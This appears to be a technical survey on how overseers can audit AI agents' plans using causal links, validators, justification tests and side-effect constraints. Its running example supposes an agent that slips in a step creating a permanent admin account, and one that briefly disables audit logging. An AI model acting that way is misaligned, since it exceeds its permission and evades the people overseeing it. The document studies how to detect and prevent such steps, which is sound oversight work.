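For an audit, it matters more whether a method keeps the agent's steps unchanged. Minimum reordering would remove the permanent admin account from the server plan as redundant, so the overseer would review a plan that the agent never proposed. Block substitution can add steps that were not in the plan. Order generalization and block deordering keep every step. An overseer who only wants the links can stop after the faster of the two.

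### Links that the language model states

Asking the agent to list its causal links takes one extra instruction. If a condition has several possible producers, the answer may also show which one the agent was relying on.

A stated link may be wrong, however. In a listed plan, a link from p to q with condition c is correct if c belongs to add(p) and pre(q), p comes before q, and no step between them makes c false. Suppose the agent creates the permanent account before the restart and states that a6 supplies `standing_admin` to a5. The link sounds plausible, a6 does produce that condition, and the order is right. The link is incorrect only because the action model does not list `standing_admin` among the preconditions of a5. If the agent could edit the action model, it could add that precondition and the false link would pass. A language model that writes both the tool descriptions and the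 links may also make the same mistake in both unintentionally.

Researchers have mostly tested simpler versions of this task. *CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could tell if one step of a recipe must come before or after another. Without worked examples, the best model reached an F1 of only 0.59. The models gave inconsistent answers to different questions about the same pair of steps. They also predicted dependence too often, perhaps because they treated the order of the recipe as a clue. In the server plan, this error would produce a false link from stopping the service to archiving the logs. Current models are much more capable, so the score is out of date, but an overseer should still check for false links.

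Models may also handle preconditions and effects differently. In *ISO-Bench* (2025), which shows one step as an image and others as text, most models were slightly better at reasoning about effects than about preconditions. Suresh Babu and Iyer found the reverse when models wrote tool descriptions from documentation, which often states what a call requires more clearly than what it changes. The two tasks are too different to support a general rule.

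Two works illustrate the remaining errors. The scoring guide in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) covers stated dependencies between physical steps, and its examples of bad answers include confusing an effect with a precondition, naming a nearby condition instead of the one that matters, and inventing hidden states. In *OrchBench* (2026), generated task graphs usually covered the necessary subtasks but lost points for redundant tasks and poor dependencies. Working agents given such graphs solved three of ten tasks instead of two, but that difference is too small to mean much, and it concerns task success, not oversight.

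Prompts can counter a model's tendency to claim too many dependencies. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) has a model mark dependencies between the rounds of a finished trace. Its prompt instructs the model to mark a dependency only if the later round "would have been impossible or clearly wrong" without the earlier one, and to leave it out by default. *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* instead trains a model to write causal links, but it tests whether the resulting plans work without checking the links themselves.

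Scoring complete links in agents' plans would require a reference set of correct links. Zhao (2026) notes in *GRADE* that no large collection of agent runs has reliable labels for what each step relied on. Until one exists, stated links are best compared with computed ones.

### Orders inferred from many traces

Past runs can show which orderings matter, even without an action model. If agents have completed the same job many times, and two steps appear in both orders, neither step is likely to depend on the other. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to cloud computing. In one of its tasks, the agent first creates a private network. It can then create a virtual switch and a security group in either order, but it must create the switch and set the group's access rules before it launches a server.

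Their program, BPOP, searches for partial orders that would make the observed traces likely. It assumes that an agent usually picks its next step from those whose predecessors are complete, and favours steps that many others are waiting for. Let F be the set of available steps, R the set of all remaining steps, and S(a) the number of remaining steps that must follow a. For a step a in F, the probability that it comes next is

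p(a) = (1 − ε) · (1 + S(a))^β / Σ_{b ∈ F} (1 + S(b))^β + ε / |R|

A step outside F gets only the last term, ε / |R|, which allows for occasional errors in the recorded order. The number β controls how strongly the agent favours steps that unlock others. The formula depends only on the choices available at each point, so BPOP doesn't have to count all the complete sequences that a partial order permits, which quickly becomes infeasible.

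BPOP samples many candidate orders and estimates how probable each ordering is. By default it keeps orderings with a probability of at least one third. The threshold is low because an unnecessary ordering only slows the job down, while a missing one can make it fail.

Li and colleagues tested BPOP on six cloud tasks with 5 to 12 steps, for which cloud architects had written the correct graphs. When the traces showed every independent pair of steps in both orders, BPOP reached an F1 of 0.95, against 0.60 for the best of the simpler methods. In a broader set of runs, F1 fell from 0.87 when the traces showed 90 per cent of these pairs in both orders to 0.41 when they showed 80 per cent. Calculating that percentage requires the correct graph, which an overseer who needs this method does not have.

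The inferred order also lacks conditions and a goal. It therefore doesn't show why one step must wait for another or distinguish the restart from the permanent account, and a task list with `blocks` and `blockedBy` fields has the same gaps. If every agent happened to create the account last, BPOP might treat that order as a requirement. The method also needs earlier successful runs of the same task, so it can't help with a plan for a new task.

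### Declared data flow

A plan can also record what information passes between its steps. *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning language in which every step declares its inputs and output. A step that summarises a document, for example, declares the document as its input and the summary as its output. The language model that performs the step receives only the declared inputs. A scheduler runs each step once its inputs are ready and stores every intermediate result under a numbered address, so a reviewer can see exactly what each step received.

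NormCode also separates steps that call a language model from those that only rearrange data, and generates a plain-language version of the plan for reviewers who do not read the notation. Its compiler checks that the plan is complete and well formed but, as Guan and colleagues note, not that it does what was intended.

The evidence for NormCode is limited to two demonstrations. A plan of about 25 steps added numbers of up to 150 digits without error, and one of about 50 steps ran NormCode's own compiler. They show that the language can express and run fairly complex plans. Guan and colleagues leave comparisons with other systems and user studies to future work, so it is unknown whether reviewers find more problems in such plans.

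Data flow misses many causal links because steps often affect one another through the state of the world. For example, the deletion step depends on the service being stopped, but stopping the service may return only a success message, which the deletion step does not take as input. Of the eleven links in the server plan, declared data flow would show the three that pass on the admin token. It might show a fourth if the deletion step took the archive's location as an input. It would miss both links to the goal, because a running service and free disk space are not data that one step passes to another.

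It would also miss the threat from the restart, which passes no data to the deletion step. NormCode can make one step wait for another, but this too records only their order.

Permissions are missing for a similar reason. The agent's ordinary user access comes from its login session, and no step passes it on. If the admin rights also came from the session instead of a token, the remaining three links would disappear. The step that creates the permanent account might return a username, but the lasting access is a change to the server. Restricting what a step receives does not by itself limit what its tools can change.

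Logging which files and database records each step reads and writes would recover some of this missing state. Zhao builds dependency graphs from such records and grades the evidence for each connection as observed in the trace, declared through extra logging, or inferred from an assumption. In Zhao's example, an agent reads a price, reserves a booking and confirms it. If the price changes between the first and last steps, the confirmation is invalid, even though every step ran in the right order. A dependency graph can show that the confirmation relied on the earlier price.

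Shared access does not establish a causal link, because two steps may use the same record without one needing the other. A dependency may also involve no shared record. For example, stopping the service changes a process and deleting the logs changes files, so a log of reads and writes might not connect the two steps.

Zhao also tested whether the recovered connections help predict which runs will fail. On three of six collections of agent runs, they predicted failure better than a simple model that used only the size of the run. Zhao then rewired the graphs at random, keeping the number of earlier steps that each step depended on. After correction for multiple tests, the real connections predicted failure no better than the rewired ones on any of the six collections. On one set of coding runs, the scores were 0.713 and 0.710, where 0.5 is chance. The rewiring could not change two of the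 four features used in the test, so the test could have missed a real difference. Still, the result means that better failure prediction is not yet evidence that a graph connects the right steps.

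## Checking a plan for missing support and threats

Once a plan's causal links and orderings are on record, a program can check whether the plan works in every order it permits. The plan passes if it meets three conditions:

1. Every precondition of every step, and every goal condition, has a causal link.
2. The orderings contain no cycle, such as a before b, b before c and c before a.
3. No step that makes a link's condition false can fall between that link's producer and consumer.

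For a link from p to q with condition c, the last rule means that for every other step t with c in del(t), the orderings must imply either t < p or q < t.

This is enough because, in any order the plan permits, each step's preconditions hold when its turn comes. The first step can only have links from the start, so its preconditions hold and it can run. When the second step comes up, its producers have run and nothing since has made its preconditions false, so it can run too. The same reasoning applies to every later step and finally to the goal.

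The program doesn't have to list every possible order of the steps. Twenty steps with no fixed order can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Instead, the program compares every link with every step, which takes 11 × 6 = 66 comparisons for the server plan and 50,000 for a plan with 100 steps and 500 links. It first works out which orderings follow from the others, which takes at most about n³ operations for n steps.

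### The two threats in the server plan

Only four of the 66 comparisons involve a step that makes the link's condition false. Stopping the service (a2) deletes `service_running`, the condition of links 3 and 11. Restarting it (a5) deletes `service_stopped`, the condition of links 6 and 8. In links 3 and 8, the deleting step is also the consumer, which is harmless because the step no longer needs the condition once it has run. The other two cases, links 6 and 11, are the threats that the partial-order planner encountered in its third round.

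A plan can remove a threat by putting the threatening step before the producer or after the consumer:

| Threat | Before the producer? | After the consumer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a5 (restart) to link 6, from a2 to a4 | No, a5 needs the stopped service that a2 supplies | Yes | a4 must come before a5 |
| a2 (stop) to link 11, from a5 to the goal | Yes, link 8 already puts a2 before a5 | No, nothing comes after the end | No new ordering |

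In *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm*, Younes (2003) calls moving the threatening step before the producer "demotion" and moving it after the consumer "promotion". Chapman uses "promotion" in the same sense. The names are easy to reverse because promotion moves the step later in the plan, so writing "before the producer" or "after the consumer" is safer.

Some threats can be removed without reordering steps. If a step deletes a file that the agent has yet to choose, it threatens a link about the audit log only if the agent might choose that log. Excluding the log from the choice removes the threat, a method called separation. If the harmful effect is conditional, a planner can also make sure that its condition is never met, as *Resolving Threats to Unsafe Links* explains. Suppose a software update restarts the service only if automatic restarts are on. The agent can then run the update between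 stopping the service and deleting the logs if it turns automatic restarts off first.

### Where the check is too strict or too slow

The check can reject a plan that works. Suppose two jobs each clear a cache and then refill it, in either order or interleaved, and a report that runs after both jobs needs a full cache. Whichever job clears the cache last will also refill it, so the cache is always full when the report runs. But a link from either refill to the report fails the check, because the other job might clear the cache in between.

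Chapman called the threatening step a "clobberer" and a step that restores the condition a "white knight", and wrote a fuller test with a clause that allows for white knights. Kambhampati and Nau (1996), in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, show that a planner can omit this clause and still find a plan whenever one exists, because it can choose an order in which one link is safe. An auditor has to judge the plan as submitted, so without the clause it may raise a false alarm. In the cache example, the plan would pass the check if it required one job to finish before the other starts.

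Kambhampati and Nau also clarify when checking becomes slow. With ordinary steps and no arguments left to choose, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a condition holds at the end of every possible order. If steps always run but have no effect when their conditions fail, the problem becomes co-NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every plan. Kambhampati and Nau show that this difficulty depends as much on the steps always running as on conditional effects, which planning researchers had often blamed alone.

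If an ordinary step cannot run, the whole plan is invalid, so a checker can examine each precondition separately. Other steps always run, but what they change depends on what ran before them. The checker may then have to follow those changes through many possible orders of the steps. Shell scripts contain many such steps, including `rm -f`.

A checker can stay fast by treating every conditional deletion as certain and relying on a conditional addition only if another link supplies the conditions it needs. Such a checker never approves a plan that fails under the action model, but it rejects some plans that would work.

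Checking can also be hard when the agent has not yet chosen a step's arguments. Kambhampati and Nau show that if a step says only "delete one of these files", and the list of files is finite, the problem is again co-NP-hard, even without conditional effects.

An overseer may also want to know whether a condition could hold after the steps run in at least one order the plan allows. This is NP-hard in general, because each step may be possible in some order without any single order making them all possible. It makes sense to check validity first, because the steps of a plan that passes can run in every allowed order, and this difficulty then doesn't arise for ordinary steps.

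### Replaying a fixed list with VAL

A validator doesn't need causal links to check a plan whose steps are in a fixed order. VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004, applies the steps in turn and compares the final state with the goal. Conditional effects are easy to handle because the whole state is known at every point. But each run checks only one order, so an overseer would need 14 runs to check every order the server plan allows.

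VAL can report the first step that fails and its unmet preconditions, but the reason may lie elsewhere in the plan. *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* describes a system, LLM-GRCR, that adds a diagnosis. It sorts failures into three kinds, each of which a small change to the server plan would produce:

| Change to the server plan | What VAL reports at a4 | Diagnosis |
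|---|---|---|
| Leave out a3 (archive logs) | `logs_archived` is missing | Missing support: no step supplies it |
| Put a3 after a4 (delete logs) | `logs_archived` is missing | Incorrect ordering: its producer comes too late |
| Put a5 (restart) between a2 and a4 | `service_stopped` is missing | Threatened support: a5 has undone it |

In the first two cases VAL's report is the same, but one plan needs a new step and the other only needs reordering.

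### How often language models' plans are valid

The best language models now match specialised planners on formal planning problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new PDDL problems from eight competition domains, without access to tools, and checked every plan with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, while the strongest classical planner solved 234 with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

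The models rely partly on what the names in a problem mean. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, but GPT-5 dropped to 152. Performance also varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one domain but 16 of 45 in another, where each classical planner solved at least 28. Even the best model failed to solve nearly a third of the problems, so a strong model's plan still needs checking.

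Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write complete plans for 1,109 tool-use tasks in *Agent Planning Benchmark*. A language model judged the plans because the tasks have no formal rules for a validator to apply.

| Model | Correct plans | Plans with logic errors | Plans that break an instruction or constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 6.3% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 6.9% | 16.7% |
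| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 11.4% | 24.4% |

A causal-link check looks for missing prerequisites and bad ordering, which are both logic errors. All three models broke instructions or constraints more than twice as often as they made logic errors. The check would miss many of those violations unless someone had expressed the instructions as preconditions or goals.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, from October 2026, uses a strict validator but describes its 50 tasks in prose. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. They were chosen because they lack built-in reasoning and the study was examining prompting methods designed for such models, so the scores don't reflect what current models can do. The best combination of model and prompt produced valid plans for 77.5 per cent of the solvable tasks. Of the plans that failed,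 89 per cent contained a step that was impossible at that point in the plan.

The same models did worse as agents that acted one step at a time, with a best score of 40 per cent. They could query the current state at any time, but did so before only 7.3 per cent of their actions. They could also have written a full plan first and then carried it out, so acting step by step did not have to lower the score.

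One version of the agent had a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action. Impossible actions ended 66 per cent of this version's attempts at solvable tasks, compared with 67 per cent without the critic. The critic had only the same history as the agent and could not query the state. A validator that tracked the state would have caught all of those actions before they ran.

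Ten of the tasks were impossible, for example because a city had lost its only truck. The models recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts. Newer models do better in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, but not consistently. When a required tool was missing, GPT-5 declined to plan in 75 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16 per cent. With an accurate action model, a causal-link check would flag any plan for such a task, because nothing would supply at least one of the required conditions.

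### Repairing plans with causal feedback

LLM-GRCR tests whether causal links help a language model plan. It uses two trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B. One writes plans by working backwards from the goal and recording a link for each condition. It learned first from examples whose links a program had recovered from valid plans, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct formatting, valid plans and consistent links. The other version repairs plans, and it learned from valid plans that the researchers had damaged by removing a supporting step, changing the order of steps or inserting a threat.

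If VAL rejects a plan, the system identifies the affected condition, the step that needs it and any step that should supply it or has undone it. The repair model then has up to three rounds to insert, delete, replace or move individual steps.

The test used 480 problems from eight domains. LLM-GRCR solved 90.83 per cent of them, while the same base model trained on plans without causal links solved 76.25 per cent. The gap was widest on the hardest problems, whose reference plans had more than about 80 steps. LLM-GRCR solved 82.50 per cent of these, and the other model solved 56.87 per cent.

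Most of the measured gain came from repair:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No causal representation, no repair | 79.38% |
| Causal representation, no repair | 81.67% |
| After one round of repair | 85.21% |
| After two rounds | 88.33% |
| After three rounds | 90.83% |

Without repair, the causal representation added only 11 solved problems out of 480, because losses in some domains offset most of the large gains in others. The share of problems solved rose in three domains and fell in five. It rose from 38 to 75 per cent in Blocksworld and from 63 to 95 per cent in Satellite, but fell from 80 to 62 per cent in Logistics and from 82 to 62 per cent in Miconic. Writing out causal links therefore doesn't reliably improve a model's planning.

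The evidence for repair is more consistent, but it doesn't show how much the causal diagnosis contributes. Changing individual steps raised the score by 9.16 percentage points over three rounds, while rewriting the whole plan raised it by 6.66. Both approaches received comparable causal feedback, so the comparison shows little about how well the model would have done with VAL's error message alone. The test problems also came from the domains used in training, whereas an agent often has to work with unfamiliar tools.

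All of these figures count problems solved, so they are not evidence about oversight.

### Translating prose plans into formal models

VAL needs a formal plan and a formal action model, but an agent's plan is usually prose. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to translate each prose plan and its setting into a state machine, and the plan's goal into a formula that is true if the goal conditions are eventually met. A program called a model checker then tested whether the state machine satisfied the formula, and classified the plan as valid or invalid.

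| | Accuracy on usable answers | Unusable translations | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, translation and model checker | 95.89% | 6.87% | 47 s |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 99.59% | none | 15 s |
| GPT-4o, translation and model checker | 52.06% | 34.61% | 16 s |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 80.37% | none | 8 s |

Both models were more accurate when they judged the plan directly. If unusable translations count as wrong, GPT-5's accuracy with the model checker falls to about 89 per cent. Ramani and colleagues also found that some of GPT-5's state machines passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. The model checker verifies only the translation, so a bad plan can pass if its translation is faulty.

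However, these were textbook problems with only a valid-or-invalid answer, and direct judgement gives an overseer less to inspect. A formal translation at least lets someone compare each condition with the original text. An engineer can also correct an action model once and then use it to check many plans.

Translating the task description is also error-prone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that model-written PDDL was usually well formed on the Planetarium benchmark, but had the right meaning in only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of cases. More elaborate systems such as *PDDLCoder* do better, with a language model that writes, tests and revises the PDDL before a classical planner uses it. *PDDLCoder* produced workable plans for 89.6 per cent of 106 problems, compared with at most 74.5 per cent for language models that planned directly. The Planetarium and *PDDLCoder* results measure different things,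 since a description with errors can still lead to a workable plan.

In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) have the agent write its plan in a small programming language, so the plan doesn't have to be translated from free prose. The plan can branch on what a tool returns, so the checker has to cover every branch. It checks that each call meets the tool's preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the organisation's policy. A language model drafts the rules from policy documents and people correct them, which took a few hours for each of three benchmarks. If a plan fails, the agent gets the errors and tries again, up to eight times.

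Most plans eventually passed when the agent could build them from smaller plans the system had already checked. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 when the agent had to write each plan as a single piece.

Checking plans alone did little to stop agents from breaking the rules. Across 50 airline tasks, it reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Some plans never passed the check, and the agent could still depart from those that did. Violations fell to zero only when a monitor also blocked forbidden calls as the agent made them.

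### Valid plans that do harm

An agent can complete a task and still break the rules. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 64 per cent of the airline tasks, but only 52 per cent without a violation. He and colleagues describe a plan that looks up a reservation, confirms that the customer made it within the past 24 hours and cancels it. The plan does what the customer asked, but it never checks whether any of the flights have already been flown, which the airline requires before a cancellation. Soteria rejects the plan because someone has written down that requirement.

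The server plan has no such rule, so it still passes with a6 in it. One such rule would make the absence of permanent admin accounts a protected condition.

A checker that helps repair plans could make the harmful step work. Suppose the agent had listed a6 first, before getting the token. VAL would stop there and report that `admin_token` was missing. A repair model could then move a6 after a1, and the corrected plan would create the permanent account without an error.

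## Finding the steps that serve a dangerous subgoal

Even when a plan passes validation, its causal links can help an overseer find the steps behind a dangerous subgoal. The overseer can follow these links backward from the permanent admin account to see which steps lead to it, and from the goal to see which steps the task uses.

### Two searches over the links

The two searches differ only in where they begin:

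```
from a dangerous condition d:
    reached = every step that makes d true

from the goal:
    reached = every step with a link to "end"

in both cases:
    while a link runs from a step p outside reached
          to a step inside reached:
        add p to reached
```

With `standing_admin` as the dangerous condition, the first search begins at a6, the only step that makes it true. It follows link 9 back to a1, which supplied the token and depends only on the start. The search from the goal begins at a4 and a5, which supply the two goal conditions, and continues to a3, a2 and a1 without reaching a6.

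| Step | Supports `standing_admin` | Supports the goal |
|---|---|---|
| a1 get admin token | yes | yes |
| a2 stop service | no | yes |
| a3 archive logs | no | yes |
| a4 delete logs | no | yes |
| a5 start service | no | yes |
| a6 create permanent admin account | yes | no |

Removing a6 is the right correction because the other five steps still form a valid plan and `standing_admin` never becomes true. Removing a1 would also prevent the account, but then the agent could not stop the service. An overseer who worries about the token itself has to limit it some other way, for example by issuing one that expires.

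Sometimes the danger is that a condition becomes false. For `audit_log_on`, the first search starts at the steps that make it false. In either case, the searches take little computation because each needs to follow a link only once.

The search from the danger works only if someone has named the dangerous condition. The search from the goal marks only steps that help reach the goal, so it would leave a6 unmarked even if the action model didn't mention `standing_admin`.

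### When a harmful step looks necessary

Suppose that creating the permanent account also issues a new admin token, so a6 makes both `standing_admin` and `admin_token` true. The agent puts a6 between deleting the logs and restarting the service. Under the latest-producer rule, the restart's token comes from a6, so link 7 now runs from a6 to a5. The search from the goal therefore reaches a6, and the account appears to support the restart. But a1 already supplied a token at the beginning, and no step has removed it.

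The earliest-producer rule gets this case right. But if a6 needed only ordinary user access, the agent could put it before a1, and that rule would credit a6 instead. Whichever rule the overseer uses, some order of the steps makes the account look useful.

The removal test does not depend on either rule. For each step, the overseer runs the validator on the plan without it. In the first arrangement, the plan still works without a6. In the second, it works without a6 or without a1, but fails if both are removed. The search from the danger then shows that a6 is the one to drop, because it supports `standing_admin` and a1 does not.

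*Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies* (Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati, 2023) defines a stricter kind of link that also catches this case. A link is "required" only if nothing else before the consumer, including the initial state, could have supplied the condition. The link from a6 to the restart is not required because a1 had already supplied a token.

The removal test tries to refute the claim that a step is necessary, while the search from the goal looks for evidence to support it. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh and Ok (2026) argue for refutation more generally, because wrong actions often pass checks that look only for supporting evidence. Their agent predicts what an action should change, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and tests these suspicions using existing observations or actions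 that change nothing. It executes the action only if none of the suspicions holds up.

### Plan justification

Fink and Yang (1993), in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, building on their work of the previous year, compare several definitions of a plan without useless steps. Their examples are about heating water:

| Type | What the definition requires | What it can leave in the plan |
|---|---|---|
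| Backward justification | Every step supplies something that the goal or another justified step uses | Microwaving water that is already hot |
| Well-justification | No single step can go | Emptying a full cup and filling it again |
| Greedy justification | No step can go, even together with the later steps that then cannot run | Some larger redundant groups |
| Perfect justification | No group of steps can go | Nothing |

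The search from the goal with latest producers amounts to backward justification, and the removal test to well-justification.

An agent on the server could do something similar to emptying and refilling the cup, but more worrying. Suppose the goal also includes `audit_log_on`, which is true at the start, and the agent adds one step that turns logging off and another that turns it back on. Neither step can be removed alone. If only the second is removed, logging stays off and the goal fails. The validator also rejects the plan if only the first is removed, because the second step requires logging to be off. Yet together the two steps achieve only a period without logging. The greedy test finds them by deleting the step that turns logging off, dropping the step that can no longer run, and confirming that the remaining plan reaches the goal.

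The greedy test also takes little compute. For a plan of n steps in a fixed order, with P preconditions and E effects in total, it takes on the order of (P + E)·n² operations. A plan with 100 steps, 500 preconditions and 500 effects would need about ten million. Partial-order plans take more operations because the plan has to keep working in every possible order. Fink and Yang give P·n⁴ for well-justification alone. Perfect justification is NP-hard even for a fixed order.

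According to Noor and Siddiqui, other researchers reinvented the greedy method in 2010 under the name Action Elimination. In 2014 Balyo and colleagues worked on the harder problem of finding the smallest sufficient part of a plan, using a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies as many weighted logical conditions as it can. An overseer rarely needs the smallest plan, because it is enough to know whether the task works without the suspicious step. *ACPBench* (2024) notes that a program can check the removal of one step, or of two consecutive steps, in polynomial time.

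In a branching plan, Sreedharan and colleagues count a step as required only if every successful run from that point depends on it. Consider an agent that takes a backup, attempts a risky upgrade, and restores the backup if the upgrade fails. If the upgrade succeeds, the run did not need the backup, so the backup does not count as required. For auditing, a weaker definition that accepts a step if any branch depends on it would raise fewer false alarms.

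### Is the subgoal necessary at all?

All of these tests start from the steps the agent chose, so they cannot show that the agent took a dangerous route when a safe one was available. Suppose the agent leaves out a1 and gets its token only by creating the permanent account. The plan then fails without a6, so a6 counts as justified under every definition in the table. To find out whether the task itself needs the account, the overseer can forbid `standing_admin` and ask a planner for another plan. The planner would return the five-step version with a1.

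*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies how to find plans that never pass through a state where a forbidden condition is true. The simplest method adds "the forbidden condition is false" to the preconditions of every action and to the goal, but it can be slow. The paper's own methods detect states from which the goal cannot be reached without breaking the ban, so the planner can abandon them early. These methods were often faster, particularly at proving that no acceptable plan exists.

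If `admin_token` is banned, the planner can prove that no plan exists, because stopping the service requires the token. The overseer then knows that the user must accept the token, give up the task or provide another tool. If the planner runs out of time instead, the overseer does not learn whether the subgoal is necessary.

A landmark can be a set of actions, but it can also be a condition that is true at some point in every valid plan. A condition that is false at the start is a landmark exactly when preventing it from ever becoming true would leave no valid plan. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, prove that deciding whether a condition is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard in general as deciding whether a plan exists.

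Some landmarks are still easy to find. Only a4 can bring the disk below 90 per cent, so its preconditions, `logs_archived` and `service_stopped`, are landmarks. Only a2 can stop the service, so its precondition, `admin_token`, is also a landmark. *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) points out that most extraction programs find only some of the landmarks to stay fast. Every condition they list is necessary, but they may miss others.

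*Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (2016) uses landmarks to rule out goals that the observed steps could not lead to. An overseer who suspects an agent of trying to copy data out could compute the landmarks for `logs_outside_network`. If a complete plan misses any of them, it cannot reach that goal with the actions described. A plan that reaches most of them may still be harmless, since ordinary maintenance also involves reading logs and opening connections.

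*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses the same idea of necessity. It treats an outcome as unintended only if, among other conditions, a careful and competent agent could have completed the task without it. One of its typical examples is removing logs when the task does not require it.

### Weld and Etzioni's First Law

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes an earlier version of the disk problem. A user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files that nobody has backed up. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot must not harm people, which takes priority over obeying them. Weld and Etzioni wanted a version of that rule that a planner could apply quickly, and they built it from the methods planners already used to handle threats.

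They define two kinds of constraint. The first, `dont-disturb(C)`, forbids the agent to make C false at any point. Let W₀ describe the initial state and Wⱼ the state after step j, and let θ replace the variables in C with particular objects. A sequence of n steps satisfies the constraint if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

where ⊨ means that the description on the left guarantees the statement on the right. A partial-order plan has to satisfy this in every possible order. The protected conditions in the server example are constraints of this kind.

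The definition protects only what is true at the start. If C requires that certain files be unreadable to others and one of them is already readable, the agent doesn't have to fix it. `dont-disturb` constraints therefore can never contradict one another. Protecting both a condition and its opposite only forbids the agent from changing whichever one is true at the start.

The second constraint, `restore(C)`, concerns only the final state Wₙ, and it gives way to the user's goal G:

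if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

For example, an agent may uncompress a file to read it, as long as it compresses the file again afterwards. If the user asked for an uncompressed file, the agent leaves it uncompressed. The priorities are therefore `dont-disturb` first, then the goal, then `restore`.

On the server, `dont-disturb(service_running)` would forbid a2 and make the task impossible, whereas `restore(service_running)` allows the outage but requires a restart. `restore(not admin_token)` would require the agent to give up its token at the end, provided the action model includes a way to revoke it.

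#### The violation test and the four repairs

Before the planner adds a step, it compares each of the step's effects with each `dont-disturb` constraint. The function `violation` returns the circumstances in which the effect would break the constraint. If the constraint is "P or Q" and the effect makes P false, the result is "not Q", since the constraint still holds if Q is true. A result of "true" means the effect always breaks the constraint, and "false" means it never does. One call takes on the order of e·c operations, where e is the number of elementary conditions in the step's effects and c is the number in the constraint, written in a standard logical form.

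In the LaTeX case, the constraint requires each file either to be on tape or to remain on the disk:

`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) or isa(f, file))`

The planner considers `rm paper.tex`, and `violation` returns "`paper.tex` is not on tape". There are four possible repairs:

| Repair | How it works | For `rm paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Accept the effect because it already holds in the initial state | Impossible, since the file exists |
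| Confront | If the effect is conditional, make its condition false before the step | Impossible, since this effect is unconditional |
| Evade | Make sure that the circumstances returned by `violation` do not hold after the step | Write the file to tape first |
| Refuse | Leave the step out and look for another way | Possible, but another way may not exist |

Disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, confronting takes time proportional to the size of the effect's condition, and refusing takes constant time. To evade, the planner has to work out what must be true before the step for the constraint to hold after it. The effect on the whole search is less predictable. Refusing leaves fewer plans to consider, but it may make the search much longer, possibly endless.

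An overseer can run the same test on a finished plan. If `dont-disturb(not standing_admin)` is in force, step a6, which creates the account, always violates it. The account does not exist at the start, a6 creates it unconditionally, and no earlier step could make it acceptable, so the only option is refusal.

For `restore`, the planner first achieves the goal safely and then adds clean-up goals for whatever it disturbed. It drops any clean-up goal it cannot achieve, so it can leave a mess that a different first plan would have avoided. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this in the cases they tried, and they suggest that clean-up is usually easy in software because most actions are reversible. An agent can undo creating an account but not sending an email.

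### Later work on side effects

One method in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) looks for the plan that leaves the fewest conditions changed between the initial and final states, not counting those in the goal. Nobody has to list the protected conditions. The full server plan has three such changes, `admin_token`, `logs_archived` and `standing_admin`. Leaving out a6 reduces the count to two, so the method would reject the account even if nobody had labeled it dangerous.

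The count also treats adding an archive the same as adding an administrator. Klassen and colleagues therefore propose measuring what a plan prevents others from doing. A goal side effect occurs if someone could have reached a goal before the plan but cannot afterwards. In their main example, a robot truck spills oil wherever it drives, and animals can no longer cross those places. The ordinary plan and the plan that changed the fewest conditions both blocked all three of the animals' goals, while the plan that aimed to preserve goals blocked one.

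Across 12 problems in four domains, every method of avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. The goal-preserving method also needs a list of the goals other people might have. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, rely on the user instead. Their agent changes only the features that the user has explicitly permitted it to change, and it can ask about others.

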